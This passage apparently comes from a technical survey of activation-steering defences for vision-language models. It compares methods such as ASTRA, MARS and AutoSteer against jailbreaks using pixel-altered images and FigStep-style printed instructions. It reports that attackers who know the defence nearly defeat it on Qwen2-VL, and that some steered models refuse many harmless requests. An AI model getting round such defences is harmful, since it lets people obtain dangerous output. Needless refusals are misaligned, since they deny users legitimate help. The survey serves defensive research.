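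One of the paper's own experiments makes the explanation less convincing. Zhang and colleagues trained the perturbation with each term separately. The share of captions with an invented object was 46.4% with only the term that pulls towards hallucination and 41.6% with only the term that preserves normal behaviour. A perturbation trained only to preserve the output should not reveal a hallucination direction, yet its vector did about as well as VTI. Combining the terms works clearly better than using either alone, but something other than a clean hallucination signal must be contributing. Zhang and colleagues also did not test MESA on MM-Vet or a similar benchmark, so the complaint about general ability remains unanswered.

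They did test whether more principal components help. The share of captions with an invented object was 31.0% with one component and 30.1% with four, and it stayed between 30.1% and 31.6% for every number from one to five. On 1,000 images, a difference of 0.9 points is nine captions, which could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues likewise found no difference between one component and three. Adding components to a fixed vector therefore seems to help very little, although neither group explains how it combines several components into one vector.

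REVIS and MESA both improve the direction but still use the same one for every image. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) measured how much less a shared vector helps than a separate one for each image. They optimised their vectors directly instead of extracting them by principal component analysis. Separate vectors lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 53.0% to 47.8%. A vector made from one randomly chosen image and applied to 500 others lowered it to 51.4%, give or take 3.1 points. The shared vector therefore kept less than a third of the improvement, and its uncertainty is larger than its gain, though Shi and colleagues take the result as evidence that steering vectors transfer between images. Separate vectors require more computation because one must be computed for every input. Later methods try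 to reduce this computation by retrieving a stored truthfulness vector or, as Parekh and colleagues do, predicting one.

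## A fixed direction with a strength set at each token: ASTRA

A constant push like VTI's causes a problem that is especially easy to see in safety work. Pushing a model away from harmful answers also affects questions about recipes and train times, and the model starts to refuse them or answer them badly. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) addresses this problem with ASTRA, a method that uses adaptive strength. The direction is fixed, but the strength is set at each token, and a token whose activation does not lean towards harm gets no push.

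ASTRA mainly targets images altered to make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Small changes to the pixels of an ordinary photograph can be enough. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the three models in the study, answered none of the harmful test requests when they came with ordinary photographs, but about two thirds when the photographs were slightly altered.

### The harm direction

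Wang and colleagues start with 16 altered images. For each one they find the regions most responsible for the harmful answer, by hiding random sets of visual tokens and measuring how the probability of a compliant reply changes. They then mask the 15 tokens that matter most and record how the model's activation changes:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[h(x_i) - h(\mathrm{mask}(x_i))\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is an altered image and $h$ is the activation of the last input token at layer 20 in the 13-billion-parameter models and layer 14 in the 7-billion-parameter one. ASTRA leaves the user's question empty, so the difference should reflect the image and not a particular request. ASTRA subtracts $v$ because it points towards harm.

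### The steering rule, term by term

Instead of a constant strength, ASTRA uses this rule:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha \cdot \max\big(\cos(h - h_0,\, v)\cdot\|h\|,\ 0\big)\cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Wang and colleagues compute $h_0$ by showing the model 21 ordinary photographs, asking what each one is about, and averaging the activations of the tokens it generates in reply. Subtracting $h_0$, which they call calibration, leaves the difference between the current token's activation and the typical activation in a harmless description.

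The cosine is negative when that difference points away from harm. Multiplying the cosine by $\|h\|$ makes the push proportional to the length of the activation. The maximum then replaces any negative value with zero. Without that step, a negative cosine would reverse the sign of the term and push a harmless token towards harm.

The last factor is the harm direction scaled to length 1. Wang and colleagues used separate validation data to choose values of $\alpha$ between 5 and 15 for different models and attacks. ASTRA applies the rule only to tokens the model generates, leaving the activations of the image and the question unchanged.

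### Two tokens with numbers

Suppose the harm direction is $v = (1, 0)$, the average activation is $h_0 = (30, 40)$ and $\alpha = 1$.

| | Harmless token | Harmful token |
|---|---|---|
| Activation $h$ | (27, 36) | (33, 44) |
| Length of $h$ | 45 | 55 |
| Cosine of $h$ with $v$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $h - h_0$ | (−3, −4) | (3, 4) |
| Cosine of $h - h_0$ with $v$ | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Size of the push | 0 | 0.6 × 55 = 33 |
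| Steered activation | (27, 36) | (0, 44) |

The two activations lie on the same line from the origin, so they have the same raw cosine with $v$. If ASTRA used that cosine, it would push the harmless token by 0.6 × 45 = 27, moving it to (0, 36) and erasing its first number. After ASTRA subtracts the average, the two tokens point in opposite directions and only the harmful one moves. Wang and colleagues introduced the subtraction because they noticed that real activations may cluster far from the origin, where they all have similar angles.

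A strength of 1 removes exactly the part of the harmful token that lies along $v$. The experiments use much larger strengths. With $\alpha = 7$, the same token would move to (−198, 44), which is far from anything the model normally produces, so the cosines in real use are presumably much smaller than 0.6. At that strength, a cosine of 0.05 still moves a token by 35% of its own length.

Calibration also doesn't prevent ASTRA from steering some harmless tokens. The differences between $h_0$ and the activations averaged to produce it sum to zero. Unless all of those differences are perpendicular to $v$, some must have a positive component along $v$, and ASTRA will steer those tokens even though they come from a plain description of a photograph. Experiments are needed to show whether this does noticeable damage.

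### Results on altered images

Wang and colleagues tested MiniGPT-4-13B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 110 harmful requests, each paired at random with one of 30 altered images. A separate classifier judged the replies. The table shows attack success rates in percent. "Small" means that no pixel value moved by more than 16 on a 0 to 255 scale, and "unlimited" means that there was no cap.

| Model | Alteration | Ordinary image, no defence | Altered image, no defence | Refusal vector from text | ASTRA |
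|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | Small | 0.00 | 67.27 | 29.09 | 6.06 |
| Qwen2-VL | Unlimited | 0.00 | 76.36 | 52.73 | 15.45 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Small | 13.64 | 51.82 | 23.64 | 4.55 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Unlimited | 13.64 | 53.64 | 19.09 | 12.43 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Small | 24.55 | 44.55 | 20.00 | 9.09 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Unlimited | 24.55 | 53.64 | 16.36 | 9.09 |

These drops are far too large to be due to chance, even with only 110 requests. On LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 the rate falls below the rate for ordinary images, so ASTRA does more than undo the alteration. The test conditions were favourable to ASTRA, though, because each vector came from images altered to the same degree as the test images. Vectors built at one degree mostly worked at others too, but the vector from unlimited alterations did less well against limited ones.

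In a second test, the models had to continue offensive text, and their continuations were scored for toxicity. With small alterations, the score fell from 50.50% to 15.52% on Qwen2-VL and from 83.70% to 36.02% on LLaVA-1.5.

A defence can succeed in these tests without the model refusing. In one published example, LLaVA-1.5 with ASTRA is asked for a plan to manipulate stock prices. It describes a lizard on a branch and speculates that someone has manipulated the image. MiniGPT-4, asked for a computer virus, replies that the picture isn't showing up. Both replies are safe, but they look more like confusion than recognition of a harmful request. Wang and colleagues argue that the defended models' answers are still valid because their perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is, stays within a reasonable range. However, a fluent answer that ignores the request would also meet that standard.

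### Refusal vectors taken from text

The column for text vectors gives results for reusing refusal directions, which are already well studied in text-only models. Wang and colleagues built a refusal vector by the method of Panickssery and colleagues. Qwen2-VL steered with it still answered 29% of the harmful requests at one extreme of alteration and 53% at the other. A vector built from text-based jailbreak prompts had almost no effect, and the model answered 68.18% and 74.55% of the requests. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks through text and attacks through altered images get past a model's safeguards in different ways.

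However, the comparison may change both the source of the direction and the rule for setting its strength. Wang and colleagues criticize the refusal vector for raising refusals on every input, which suggests that they added it at a constant strength, whereas ASTRA sets the strength at each token.

Some evidence suggests that the rule matters a great deal. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) took refusal directions from text alone and applied them to images in a method called MARS. They found that activations for images share a large component that points towards refusal whatever the picture shows. Their remedy, which resembles ASTRA's calibration, is to subtract the average activation for plain, randomly coloured images and steer only if the remainder points towards refusal.

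With this correction, Qwen3-VL refused to caption 78.5% of unsafe images, up from 14.2%, but only 2.2% of safe ones. Without the correction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images instead of 7.3%, and InternVL 3.5 refused 63.9% instead of 10.3%.

MARS also sets its strength differently from ASTRA. It uses the projection on the refusal direction only to determine whether to steer. The strength is the distance from the current activation to the nearer of two reference points, the average activation for text requests the model accepts and the average for those it refuses. This removes the need to tune $\alpha$, but on Qwen3.5, accuracy on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal.

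The unsafe images in these tests openly show or spell out something harmful, so the tests don't contradict Wang and colleagues' result for innocent-looking photographs with altered pixels. But the broader idea that directions from text can't work on images no longer holds. Text-derived vectors can help with perception as well as safety.

### Calibration and region selection

Wang and colleagues removed parts of ASTRA one at a time on Qwen2-VL to see what each contributes. The "whole image" direction is the difference between an altered image and an empty one, without selecting regions. The figures are again attack success rates in percent.

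| Direction | Average subtracted | Small alteration | Unlimited alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 67.27 | 76.36 |
| Random noise | Yes | 64.55 | 76.36 |
| Whole image | No | 60.91 | 75.45 |
| Selected regions | No | 50.00 | 72.73 |
| Whole image | Yes | 46.82 | 22.73 |
| Selected regions | Yes | 6.06 | 15.45 |

Calibration and selecting regions each achieve little alone against small alterations, but together they nearly eliminate the attack. Calibration provides most of the protection against unlimited alterations, and selecting regions adds only seven points. The random-vector control shows that the rule depends on a meaningful direction and doesn't protect the model just by disturbing it.

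The ablation may overstate the effect of calibration. The paper's formula without calibration also lacks the factor $\|h\|$. If the ablation used that formula as printed, with the same $\alpha$, the uncalibrated versions steered much more weakly, and this explains part of the difference in results. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they retuned the strength for each row.

### The cost on harmless requests

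On MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL, a constant strength protected against toxic output but clearly lowered MM-Vet scores as the strength increased. The adaptive rule kept the scores much steadier. At the chosen settings, Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score fell from 49.13 to 48.66 and LLaVA-1.5's from 32.62 to 30.55, while MiniGPT-4's rose from 19.40 to 20.62. The test used 100 questions, so even LLaVA's two-point drop could be noise. The models also complied with harmless requests that sound dangerous about as often as before.

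Three groups have since tested ASTRA as a baseline, and all three found larger losses on at least some models. Their papers are *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2025), *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025) and *Activation Steering Meets Preference Optimization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind REVIS).

| Measured by | Model | MM-Vet, unsteered | MM-Vet, ASTRA |
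|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.13 | 48.66 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32.62 | 30.55 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 50.1 |
| Zeng and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.1 | 25.3 |
| Park and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.5 | 29.0 |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen-VL-Chat | 48.7 | 40.1 |
| Park and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.8 | 37.1 |
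| Wu, Jin and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 28.60 | 14.90 |
| Wu, Jin and colleagues | MiniGPT-4-13B | 32.58 | 17.70 |

Each of these groups was promoting a rival method, and some of the numbers are odd. Wu, Jin and colleagues report that ASTRA cut Qwen2-VL's score on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, from 1,630 to 685, while the model's scores on two other benchmarks of visual understanding rose slightly. A change in answer format, for example, could produce that pattern. Still, a small loss appears even in the milder re-tests, and the large losses were on LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen-VL-Chat, which Wang and colleagues never tuned ASTRA for. As Park and colleagues point out, the strength, and often the layer, must be tuned for each model, and the adaptive rule doesn't change that.

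ASTRA adds little delay because its rule needs only a few vector operations per token. Qwen2-VL took 27.98 milliseconds per token with ASTRA and 27.43 without it, compared with 245 for JailGuard, a defence that generates several answers and compares them. Zeng and colleagues timed whole responses and found a larger slowdown: LLaVA-1.5 took 2.52 seconds on MM-Vet with ASTRA and 1.71 without it. Longer answers or a slower implementation could explain the difference. Most of the computation comes earlier, in preparing the altered images and finding the responsible regions for each new model.

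### Unfamiliar attacks and informed attackers

Wang and colleagues also tested the vectors built from small alterations on other kinds of attack. On 80 MM-SafetyBench items that combine a generated picture with printed text, the attack success rate fell from 43.25% to 8.75% on MiniGPT-4 and from 55.00% to 25.00% on LLaVA-1.5. The drop was smaller on Qwen2-VL, from 61.25% to 40.00%. With printed text alone, Qwen2-VL's rate fell only from 38.75% to 33.75%.

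Re-tests of ASTRA have also given uneven results. Zeng and colleagues found that it cut the average success rate of eight kinds of attack from 62.8% to 9.7% on LLaVA-1.5, but only from 25.6% to 22.5% on a 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4. Park and colleagues found that it protected LLaVA-1.5 well against altered images (43.1% to 17.4%) but very little on SPA-VL, a collection of harmful questions about unaltered images (47.2% to 41.5%). A direction built from altered images seems to capture something about harm in general, but also much that is specific to the alterations.

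In the hardest test, the attacker knows the model, the harm direction, the average activation and the strength, and prepares images against the defended model.

| Model, small alteration | No defence | ASTRA, attacker unaware | ASTRA, attacker informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 44.55 | 9.09 | 13.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.82 | 4.55 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.27 | 6.06 | 58.16 |

On Qwen2-VL, the protection against jailbreaks nearly disappears when the attacker knows about ASTRA. With unlimited alterations, the jailbreak rate is 69.09%, compared with 76.36% with no defence and 15.45% when the attacker doesn't know about ASTRA. Wang and colleagues describe the protection as robust in most cases, which is fair for MiniGPT-4 but not for jailbreaks of Qwen2-VL. ASTRA protected Qwen2-VL better against toxicity, which was 24.56%, compared with 50.50% with no defence. Full knowledge of a defence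 is a demanding assumption, but it is realistic for an open model with a published steering vector.

### One line for every input

ASTRA steers along one fixed direction and varies only the strength, which it sets at each token. The same model can therefore write a recipe almost undisturbed and then receive a strong push two words into a harmful plan. A request for malware, a hateful slogan and a question about dosages all move the activation along the same line, by different amounts. If one request calls for a flat refusal and another for advice to see a doctor, ASTRA can't steer the model toward the right answer in each case. Methods that use a trained probe to decide when to intervene replace the cosine with a better detector, but that alone doesn't give them a second direction.

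Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, loosen this restriction in a method called NullSteer. They replace the single direction with a matrix:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda\, M P h$$

$P$ removes every part of the activation that also occurs in a set of harmless examples. $M$, fitted to harmful examples, maps the remainder to a vector that steers the model towards refusal. The size of this vector depends on the activation, and its direction can too. For the harmless examples, $Ph$ is zero, so their activations don't change.

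The measured gain over ASTRA is small. On Qwen2-VL with small alterations, the attack success rate fell from 6.06% to 4.21%, a difference of about two requests out of 110. The guarantee for harmless inputs is also limited. Zhu and colleagues report that about eight harmless activations are enough to estimate $P$, but eight vectors cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions, so a new harmless token will nearly always have a component outside their span that $M$ can act on.

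## Probes that decide when to intervene: Internal Activation Revision and AutoSteer

Researchers train a probe, the small classifier that reads a model's activations, on labelled examples such as harmful and harmless requests. The simplest kind computes

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If $p(h)$ estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, it can switch steering on or scale it:

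$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[p(h) \ge \tau]\,v \qquad\quad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, p(h)\,v$$

The bracket on the left equals 1 when the estimate reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the switch adds $5v$ for a request scored 0.8, and the scaled version adds $4v$. For a request scored 0.1, the switch adds nothing and the scaled version adds $0.5v$. ASTRA also computes its strength from the activation, but it projects the activation onto a fixed direction instead of using a trained probe.

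*ARGUS* (2025), a defence against instructions hidden in images and other inputs, uses the probe's boundary to determine the size of the push. It pushes the activation just far enough to cross the boundary and reach a set distance on the other side. If an activation lies 2 units on the wrong side and the target is 3 units on the right side, the push is 5 units.

Two safety methods from 2025 use probes quite differently. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation Revision*, use them to study the model and to look for places to steer, but then steer every input. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, use one as a switch in a method called AutoSteer. (These are not the Li and Wu groups behind POPE and REVIS.)

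### Internal Activation Revision: layers and heads

Each layer's attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each gathering its own information from earlier tokens. Li and colleagues trained a probe on every head to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones. Probe accuracy was poor and uneven in the lowest layers, but from the sixth layer on it averaged over 90%, with little difference between heads. Accuracy was therefore not a good basis for choosing among heads, and the method steers 70% of the heads in a single layer. Steering 80% lowered accuracy on ordinary questions and hardly improved safety.

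Probe accuracy is a weak guide to which heads matter because it shows only that a head's output contains information about safety, not that the model uses it. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) instead ranks heads by the effect of removing them. Removing the top five made vision-language models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused. Some heads evidently matter much more than others, even if probe accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

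For the steering vectors, Li and colleagues compared three kinds of contrast data:

- 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all with images;
- 200 harmful text requests, each with a refusal and a compliant answer;
- 200 harmful requests with images, each with a safe and an unsafe answer.

They took the activation of the last token and tried two ways of turning the examples into a vector. One is the difference between the average safe and average unsafe activation. The other is the probe's weight vector $w$, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. (The paper describes the difference as pointing from safe to unsafe, which must be a slip, since adding that would make the model less safe.)

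The two vectors can differ a lot. Suppose safe and unsafe activations differ on average by (2, 1), and the two numbers vary independently within each group, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A standard linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.5, 4). The classifier gives the second number more weight because it separates the groups more reliably, even though the first number changes more between safe and unsafe answers. A good direction for detection may therefore be a poor one for steering.

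The mean difference did work better here, but this isn't a general rule. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested a text-only model and found the same pattern for deception and awareness of high stakes, but the reverse for sycophancy.

Li and colleagues add their vectors at one of two places. Write $m$ for the activation after a layer's attention part and before its other half, a small network called the MLP:

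$$\text{layer:}\quad h_{l+1} = m + \mathrm{MLP}(m) + \alpha r$$

$$\text{heads:}\quad m = h_l + \sum_{k} O_k\,(a_k + \alpha\,\theta_k r_k)$$

Layer revision adds $r$ to the residual stream at the end of the layer. Head revision adds a separate vector $r_k$ to the output $a_k$ of each selected head ($\theta_k = 1$) before the matrix $O_k$ projects that output into the residual stream.

This is less targeted than it sounds, because the matrices don't depend on the input, so the sum of the added parts, $\alpha \sum_k \theta_k O_k r_k$, is again one fixed vector. It differs from $r$ in where it enters and what it contains. The head vectors come only from what the heads contribute at that layer, while $r$ comes from everything the residual stream has accumulated so far.

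### Safety and helpfulness on three models

The table gives results for the best combination, which uses mean difference to turn safe and unsafe answers to requests with images into vectors. The first four columns of numbers are attack success rates and the last two are accuracy on ordinary questions, all in percent. SafeBench images contain printed harmful instructions. The next two columns use the safety dataset VLGuard, the first with harmful questions about harmless images and the second with harmful images.

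| Model | Steering | SafeBench | Harmful question | Harmful image | MM-SafetyBench | ScienceQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 70.0 | 55.4 | 68.3 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 75.2 |
| | Layer | 27.9 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 25.5 | 60.8 | 75.0 |
| | Heads | 22.5 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 63.7 | 75.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 78.4 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 82.3 | 74.9 | 78.5 |
| | Layer | 32.2 | 26.1 | 30.9 | 27.0 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
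| | Heads | 28.8 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 25.6 | 65.9 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 73.2 | 53.9 | 64.7 | 73.2 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| | Layer | 26.9 | 22.0 | 24.9 | 24.3 | 63.1 | 76.1 |
| | Heads | 23.6 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 24.4 | 64.1 | 76.1 |

The safety gains are large on all three models, and about as large on SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench as on VLGuard, which supplied the contrast data. But scores on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fall by seven to nine points, which is more than the "minimal" loss of helpfulness that Li and colleagues describe. Head revision scores three points higher there than layer revision on LLaVA-1.5-7B, one point higher on Qwen2-VL and no higher on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA.

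Li and colleagues chose the layer and strength using a score that adds the average fall in attack success to three times the average change in accuracy. For head revision on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score is 45.3 − 3 × 3.65 = 34.35. They computed it across seven layers and four strengths on the same benchmarks they report, so the table shows best cases. The main text gives layer 19 as the best for head revision, but the appendix refers to layer 9, where the best score was only 27.5.

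A bigger worry is that the judge was Perspective API, a service built to detect toxic comments, which may not classify politely worded instructions for making a drug as toxic.

The choice of contrast data had a larger effect than the choice between heads and layers. With head revision and mean differences, the composite score averaged over the three models was 31.7 when the contrast data were answers to requests with images, 20.2 when they were the harmful and harmless requests, and 11.1 when they were text-only answers. Using probe weights instead of mean differences lowered the score from 31.7 to 23.7.

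### AutoSteer: a probe as a switch

AutoSteer starts by choosing a layer for its probe. Wu and colleagues took harmful questions and had GPT-4o replace the harmful words with harmless ones, keeping the sentence structure. At each layer $l$ they subtracted the activation of the harmless version from that of the harmful one, which gives a difference $\delta_i$ for each pair, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of differences:

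$$\mathrm{SAS}(l) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\delta_i, \delta_j)$$

This Safety Awareness Score is 1 if harmfulness shifts every activation in the same direction and near 0 if the shifts are unrelated. Choosing a layer by this score gives layer 20 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and layer 24 in Chameleon-7B, a model that converts images into tokens directly and processes them together with text from the start. The score is a useful but imprecise guide. On harmful text, probes at layers 4 and 8 of LLaVA-OneVision did better than later ones, and Chameleon's best probe on harmful text with harmful images was at layer 16.

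The probe is a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. Wu and colleagues trained it on 3,000 harmful questions from VLSafe, a dataset that pairs harmful questions with harmless images, and 3,000 harmless counterparts. It outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. Below 0.5 the model answers as usual. At 0.5 or above, AutoSteer changes the vector $e_u$ that the model uses to score each possible next token $u$:

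$$e_u \leftarrow (I + \epsilon W)\, e_u$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $\epsilon$ is the strength, set to 0.1. Wu and colleagues trained the matrix $W$ to make the model answer harmful questions with one standard apology and refusal. The model scores a token by the dot product $c \cdot e_u$, where $c$ is its final activation. Changing every $e_u$ in this way has the same effect as adding $\epsilon W^{\top} c$ to $c$, so AutoSteer is a form of activation steering at the very end of the model.

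The table compares AutoSteer with applying $W$ to every input. ToViLaG+ is a set of toxic text and images that Wu and colleagues rebuilt for this purpose. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Test | LLaVA-OV, unsteered | Always steered | AutoSteer | Chameleon, unsteered | Always steered | AutoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe, harmful text (attack success) | 60.0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 67.8 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
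| ToViLaG+, harmful text | 44.8 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 51.6 | 17.2 | 18.8 |
| ToViLaG+, harmful image | 70.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 29.3 | 43.7 |
| ToViLaG+, both | 30.0 | 1.2 | 9.6 | 56.1 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| RealWorldQA (accuracy) | 61.8 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| MMMU (accuracy) | 48.4 | 47.8 | 48.4 | – | – | – |

On LLaVA-OneVision, AutoSteer gets most of the safety benefit without lowering the model's scores on the two ordinary tests. But steering every input reduced the number of correct answers on RealWorldQA by only about five out of 500, so the probe had very little damage to prevent. Chameleon's score of 6% is too low to show whether steering preserves its abilities.

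The gap between the steered columns comes mostly from harmful requests that the probe missed. When text and image were both harmful, LLaVA-OneVision gave about 40 more unsafe answers out of 500 when steered with the probe than when steered without it.

### Missed requests and needless refusals

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also interferes with more harmless ones. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmless requests and 20 harmful ones:

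| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests steered | Share of interventions that are needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 50 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 42% |

At the lower threshold, the probe flags only 5% of harmless requests, but three quarters of the requests it intervenes on are harmless. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, therefore also measure how many harmful requests a probe catches when it flags 1% of harmless ones.

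Nearly all the scores from AutoSteer's probe are close to 0 or 1, so the threshold is hard to use as a fine control, and scaling the steering strength by the score would do little more than turn steering on or off. One request that led to an unsafe answer scored 0.0007, too low for any practical threshold to catch.

Intermediate steering strengths can also make answers less safe than no steering. Wu and colleagues asked a model how to steal skis without the owners noticing. At a strength of 0.03, it gave more detailed suggestions than it did without steering. It drifted off topic at 0.06, returned to unsafe advice at 0.07 and refused at 0.08.

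The best evidence that a risk estimate is worth having comes from Park and colleagues, whose own method, MoRAS, moves the activation part of the way towards an average refusal:

$$h \leftarrow h + r\,(\mu - h)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation when the model refuses, and $r$ is the estimated risk. To estimate $r$, MoRAS adds a one-sentence description of the image and a safety instruction to the request, then compares the model's first three output tokens with a typical refusal. It doesn't use a trained probe for this.

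With $r$ fixed at 0.75 for every input, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 0.8% of the harmful SPA-VL requests, but its MM-Vet score fell from 30.5 to 6.2. With $r$ estimated for each input, it answered 7.6% of them and its MM-Vet score stayed at 30.5.

AutoSteer did much worse when Park and colleagues tested it on XSTest and OR-Bench, two benchmarks of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised the rate of needless refusals from 4.0% to 62.4% on XSTest and from 23.4% to 89.3% on the hard subset of OR-Bench. ASTRA barely changed either rate. Park and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their tests could reveal a problem that RealWorldQA and MMMU could not, because the questions in those two benchmarks don't resemble harmful requests.

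### Inputs unlike the training data

Li and colleagues tested whether probes trained to detect harmful text requests also detect harmful requests with images. They trained one probe for each attention head of LLaVA-1.5-7B on one collection of text requests. On a second text collection, about 85% of the probes were more than 80% accurate. On requests with images, nearly all were about as accurate as guessing. According to the paper, the image collection contains only harmful requests, so this accuracy means the probes missed about half of them. The test does not measure false alarms.

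AutoSteer's probe transferred better. It was trained on harmful questions paired only with harmless pictures, yet in LLaVA-OneVision it detected toxic pictures paired with harmless questions. One plausible reason is that every training example included an image, so the presence of one was no longer unfamiliar. However, only the probes at layers 16 and 20 detected these pictures. In Chameleon, no layer's probe did, which explains the weak result for harmful images in the table. The harmless examples in this test came from RealWorldQA, so the test also doesn't show whether the probe would classify an ordinary photograph with a request to describe it as harmless.

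Park and colleagues tried AutoSteer on harder cases. FigStep, the attack behind SafeBench, puts a harmful instruction in the image and uses the text only to ask the model to fill in a list. The first three columns of numbers show attack success rates before and after adding AutoSteer.

| Model | SPA-VL | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.2 → 8.3 | 59.3 → 55.0 | 40.1 → 37.6 | 30.5 → 29.3 |
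| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.8 → 9.1 | 61.6 → 56.2 | 41.0 → 35.4 | 35.6 → 35.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 15.1 → 0.2 | 22.0 → 2.3 | 26.1 → 15.2 | 52.8 → 47.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 12.5 → 2.3 | 52.4 → 46.4 | 33.1 → 28.6 | 48.7 → 43.8 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 27.6 → 5.1 | 22.6 → 15.8 | 21.8 → 18.9 | 50.1 → 46.7 |

AutoSteer works well on SPA-VL, whose questions resemble its training data. On models other than LLaVA-OneVision, it does little when the harmful part is printed in the image.

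Research on text-only models suggests that such probes learn the phrasing of harmful requests rather than their harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets but often failed on new ones. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.5% on the held-out examples but recognised only 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The probes also flagged most requests that kept the phrasing of a harmful request but not its content, such as a question about making bread instead of a bomb. They flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless XSTest requests as well.

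The two texts in each AutoSteer training pair have the same sentence structure, but GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in one of them, so the probe can separate them by vocabulary, though not by phrasing. Relying on vocabulary would explain both the needless refusals on XSTest and the failures on FigStep, where the text contains no suspicious words.

David and Fomin found a partial remedy for text-only models. They append a short instruction asking the model to classify the request, then apply the probe at the end of that instruction. On datasets the probe had not seen, this raised the AUC by up to about 4 points in two of three models and by very little in the third, whose AUC was already close to the maximum. The method ranked requests about as well with the labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign".

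### The same refusal for every risk

Like ASTRA, these methods are limited to one kind of safe answer for every risk, and even a perfect probe would not change that. AutoSteer's matrix $W$ makes one standard refusal more likely, Internal Activation Revision adds the same vector for every request, and MoRAS moves every risky activation towards the same average refusal.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, relax this for text-only models by estimating a separate risk for each category of harm and combining the categories' safety directions according to those risks. A single score for "harmful" isn't enough to choose that combination, because it determines only whether to steer and how strongly.

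## Mean differences between concepts: gender debiasing and safety

Steering can also use more specific concepts than "safe" and "harmful". In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) sort a model's activations into groups that each represent a recognisable concept, such as a skier or a tennis player. They steer from one concept to another by adding the difference between the two groups' average activations. They use these groups first to trace what fine-tuning changes inside a model, then to make captions gender-neutral and make a model refuse harmful requests.

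### Finding the concepts behind a word

The procedure comes from *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024). It handles one word at a time, such as "dog". The model captions a large collection of images, and the procedure keeps the images where the word appears in both the model's caption and one written by a person. From each one, it takes one activation from a deep layer, at the point where the model first produces the word. That activation reflects the particular dog in the picture as well as the word.

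Khayatan and colleagues group these activations with K-means, usually into 20 groups per word, and each group's centre is a concept vector. K-means starts with a guess at the K centres, assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. For example, if the activations for "dog" were (1, 5), (2, 5), (8, 1) and (8, 2), and K were 2, the centres would settle at (1.5, 5) and (8, 1.5).

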